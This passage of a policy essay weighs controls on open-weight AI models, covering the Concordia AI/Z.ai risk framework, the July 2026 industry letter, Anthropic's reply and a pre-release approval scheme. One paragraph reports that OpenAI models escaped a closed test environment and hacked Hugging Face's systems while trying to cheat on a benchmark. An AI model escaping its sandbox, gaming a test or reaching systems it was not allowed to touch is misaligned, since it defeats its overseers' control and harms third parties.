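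Controls on American open-weight models could backfire. An essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models whatever happens, so shutting down American models would push them towards Chinese ones. DeepSeek's popularity in countries that OpenAI doesn't serve makes this plausible, though open weights explain at most part of that popularity.

### Why Concordia AI and Z.ai want lower thresholds for open models

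In their November 2026 framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest how a developer can decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. They recommend weighing four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where and how people will use the model, and who can oversee them.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, from criminals to accidents.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do once a skilled attacker has trained it further.
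- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the environment, the threats and the model's abilities is greater than society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai give no formula for this and call for an overall judgement.

They want a lower capability threshold for open models because the developer can't rely on monitoring or bans to stop misuse. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model, the model is good enough for 5 per cent of them to succeed, and the host stops 80 per cent of those. The number of successful attacks is

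1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10

Nobody stops users of a private copy, so an open model would have to let only 1 per cent succeed to cause no more harm:

1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10

If the lack of monitoring also attracts twice as many attackers, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. Concordia AI and Z.ai add that unskilled attackers can use copies whose safeguards someone else has removed.

Their framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model, whose risks are acceptable even after modification, but should stage or restrict access to a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. They want the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and much lighter checks for models far behind, so a small developer with an ordinary model would have little to do.

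Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. A model that is good at exploiting known software flaws might be tolerable in a country that installs updates within three days and dangerous in one that takes a month. But a developer can't publish weights in only one country. It would have to either consider the least prepared places its model will reach, which could rule out many releases, or accept that some people will bear more risk than others.

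All of this is voluntary. Concordia AI and Z.ai set no numerical limit specific to open models, name no one who could overrule a developer, and do not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm. They also leave out the risk of humans losing control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

One example in the framework reflects Z.ai's commercial interest. The framework presents GLM-5.3's delayed release as good practice and says that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, before the weights came out, so the statement can only describe a plan. The framework is still notable because a leading publisher of open weights states in it that some models should stay closed.

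### The July 2026 letter and Nvidia's case

Kimi K3's release in July alarmed American AI companies, and some US officials reportedly considered banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 prompted an industry campaign to defend open weights. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it. The signatories include Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Google and OpenAI.

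The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and have trouble tracing modified versions. They argue against a ban because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders may not notice when such a model goes wrong.

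They got a good example that month when OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two models between 9 and 13 July, the Daily Signal reports. Hugging Face investigated this break-in with GLM-5.2. The incident shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every disaster, and that a defender can need a model under its own control. It doesn't show that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do.

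The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it. The comparison only partly works, because nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer can find a faulty line of code. And although users can install repaired software, an attacker has no reason to install a safer model.

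The letter's signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. A company could agree to all of this and still support safety tests, since the signatories never define a premature restriction.

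Three days later, the chipmaker Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other members. It wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", but also says the world needs both open and closed models. Nvidia publishes its own models. Tom's Hardware reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June with 550 billion weights, scored 47.7 on one index of general ability, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

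### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals or spies, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

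Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on large-scale distillation.

His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, a risk he thinks may be greater with open weights than with closed ones. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, but would fully exempt weaker models from startups and universities. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

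Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who gains from wide access. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wants such questions answered through testing before release. Tests can show what a model knows, but not fully how attackers and defenders will use it over the following years, so a regulator would still have to guess.

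He also mentions modular training, a possible way to make open models safer. The developer confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training and withholds those parts when it publishes the rest. Concordia AI and Z.ai note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Who stands to gain

Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Cloud companies earn money by hosting models they didn't have to train, and startups can build products on them cheaply. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and in July both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios points out that strong open models could reduce the two companies' profits.

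These interests don't fully predict the companies' positions. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they mostly sell closed models. Signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything and both companies also publish smaller models.

The Next Web quotes critics who say Anthropic refused to sign because open weights compete with its business. One of them, Kai-Fu Lee, founded an open-model company himself. The article notes that Amodei has made the same argument about losing control of published weights for years, so he didn't invent it in response to Kimi K3.

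Other critics object to Anthropic's reasoning. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's complaint about distillation hard to understand from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also argues that Anthropic, which sells models to the American military, is worried about the wrong state having powerful AI, which may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. This second objection applies mainly to Amodei's first worry, because a pandemic would be just as bad whichever country's model helped to cause it.

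Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If he's right, Anthropic asked for less in private than its July statement suggests.

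Some critics of the signatories also oppose a ban. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea", but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from rules on reducing risk. MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls for the same mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as for any others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends a mix of open and closed models and argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, which conflicts with Anthropic's position on China policy.

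### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Hardly anyone in this debate openly asks for a general ban on open weights. The two sides disagree on narrower questions, and better evidence could settle only some of them.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do open models help defenders more than attackers? | Facts | Records of attacks and repairs before and after major releases |
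| Does distillation explain why Chinese models are so close? | Facts | Training records, or experiments with and without a stronger model's answers |
| Would American limits push users to Chinese models? | Facts | Data on which models organisations switch to |
| Must someone show harm before the government restricts a model? | Values | A political decision about how much risk to accept |
| Is it better to depend on an American company or to accept less monitoring? | Values | Different countries may reasonably choose differently |
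| Should the United States stay ahead of China? | Values | Evidence about the consequences, but not evidence alone |

The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants tests before release. Waiting for harm makes sense if the government can correct a mistake later. With open weights it can't, so the case for testing first is stronger than for most products. But a rule based on feared harm can deprive people of benefits for years, and those losses are harder to notice than an attack.

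Some disputes mix facts and values. A hospital in Lyon and an official in Washington might agree that publishing a model slightly raises the risk of cyberattacks. The hospital may still want the weights, and more testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the hospital fears losing access to a hosted model more than it fears the extra attacks.

### Would pre-release approval work?

Suppose the United States required approval before anyone published a model above a certain capability threshold. If the threshold were 5 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, a test in which models attack known browser flaws, GLM-5.2, which scored 3.37, could be published without approval. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 5.22, and GLM-5.3, which scored 8.34, would need approval.

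Most small developers would be far below the threshold, and the test is cheap. But in the Japanese institute's first attempt, unsuitable settings put GLM-5.3, the strongest of the three models, far below the threshold too, so it would have passed as harmless. Other developers could use unsuitable settings through carelessness or on purpose, so the regulator would need to repeat some tests itself.

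A review would be a greater financial burden for a small developer that did cross the threshold than for a large one. If a full review cost $1 million, it would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $500 million model but 10 per cent to that of a $10 million model. Small developers would also cross the threshold more often each year as training became more efficient. The government could remove the cost disadvantage by paying for the reviews, but they would still cause delay.

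The rule would also have to deal with modified models. People publish hundreds of uncensored models a month, and no regulator could review each one. It would make more sense to test the original model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and exempt small modifications. A developer that added a lot of new training in hacking or biology would have to apply again.

Foreign models are the bigger problem. In December 2026 the best open-weight model comes from Moonshot, so blocking Amazon's weaker Ergo would take little away from attackers. If an American developer later took the lead and a Chinese one was four months behind, blocking the American model would give defenders about four months to repair flaws. But hospitals and researchers would also wait four months, and might then adopt the Chinese model.

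The United States could extend the rule to foreign models by barring American sharing sites and hosts from offering them without approval. Government testers could download the published weights themselves, so they wouldn't need Moonshot's cooperation. The restriction would hinder casual users and customers of American hosts, but a gang could still download the files from a Chinese site. Law-abiding American companies would then lose access to a model that their attackers still had.

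Requiring approval above a threshold could therefore prevent harm from a model that nobody abroad can match, but it would offer much less protection once foreign developers had published an equally capable one. It would work far better if China applied a similar rule. Anthropic wants the law to require tests before release, and Z.ai has helped write a framework that recommends them, so the two competitors agree on more than their governments have yet put into law. They could still disagree about who should run the tests and who should decide whether a model is released.
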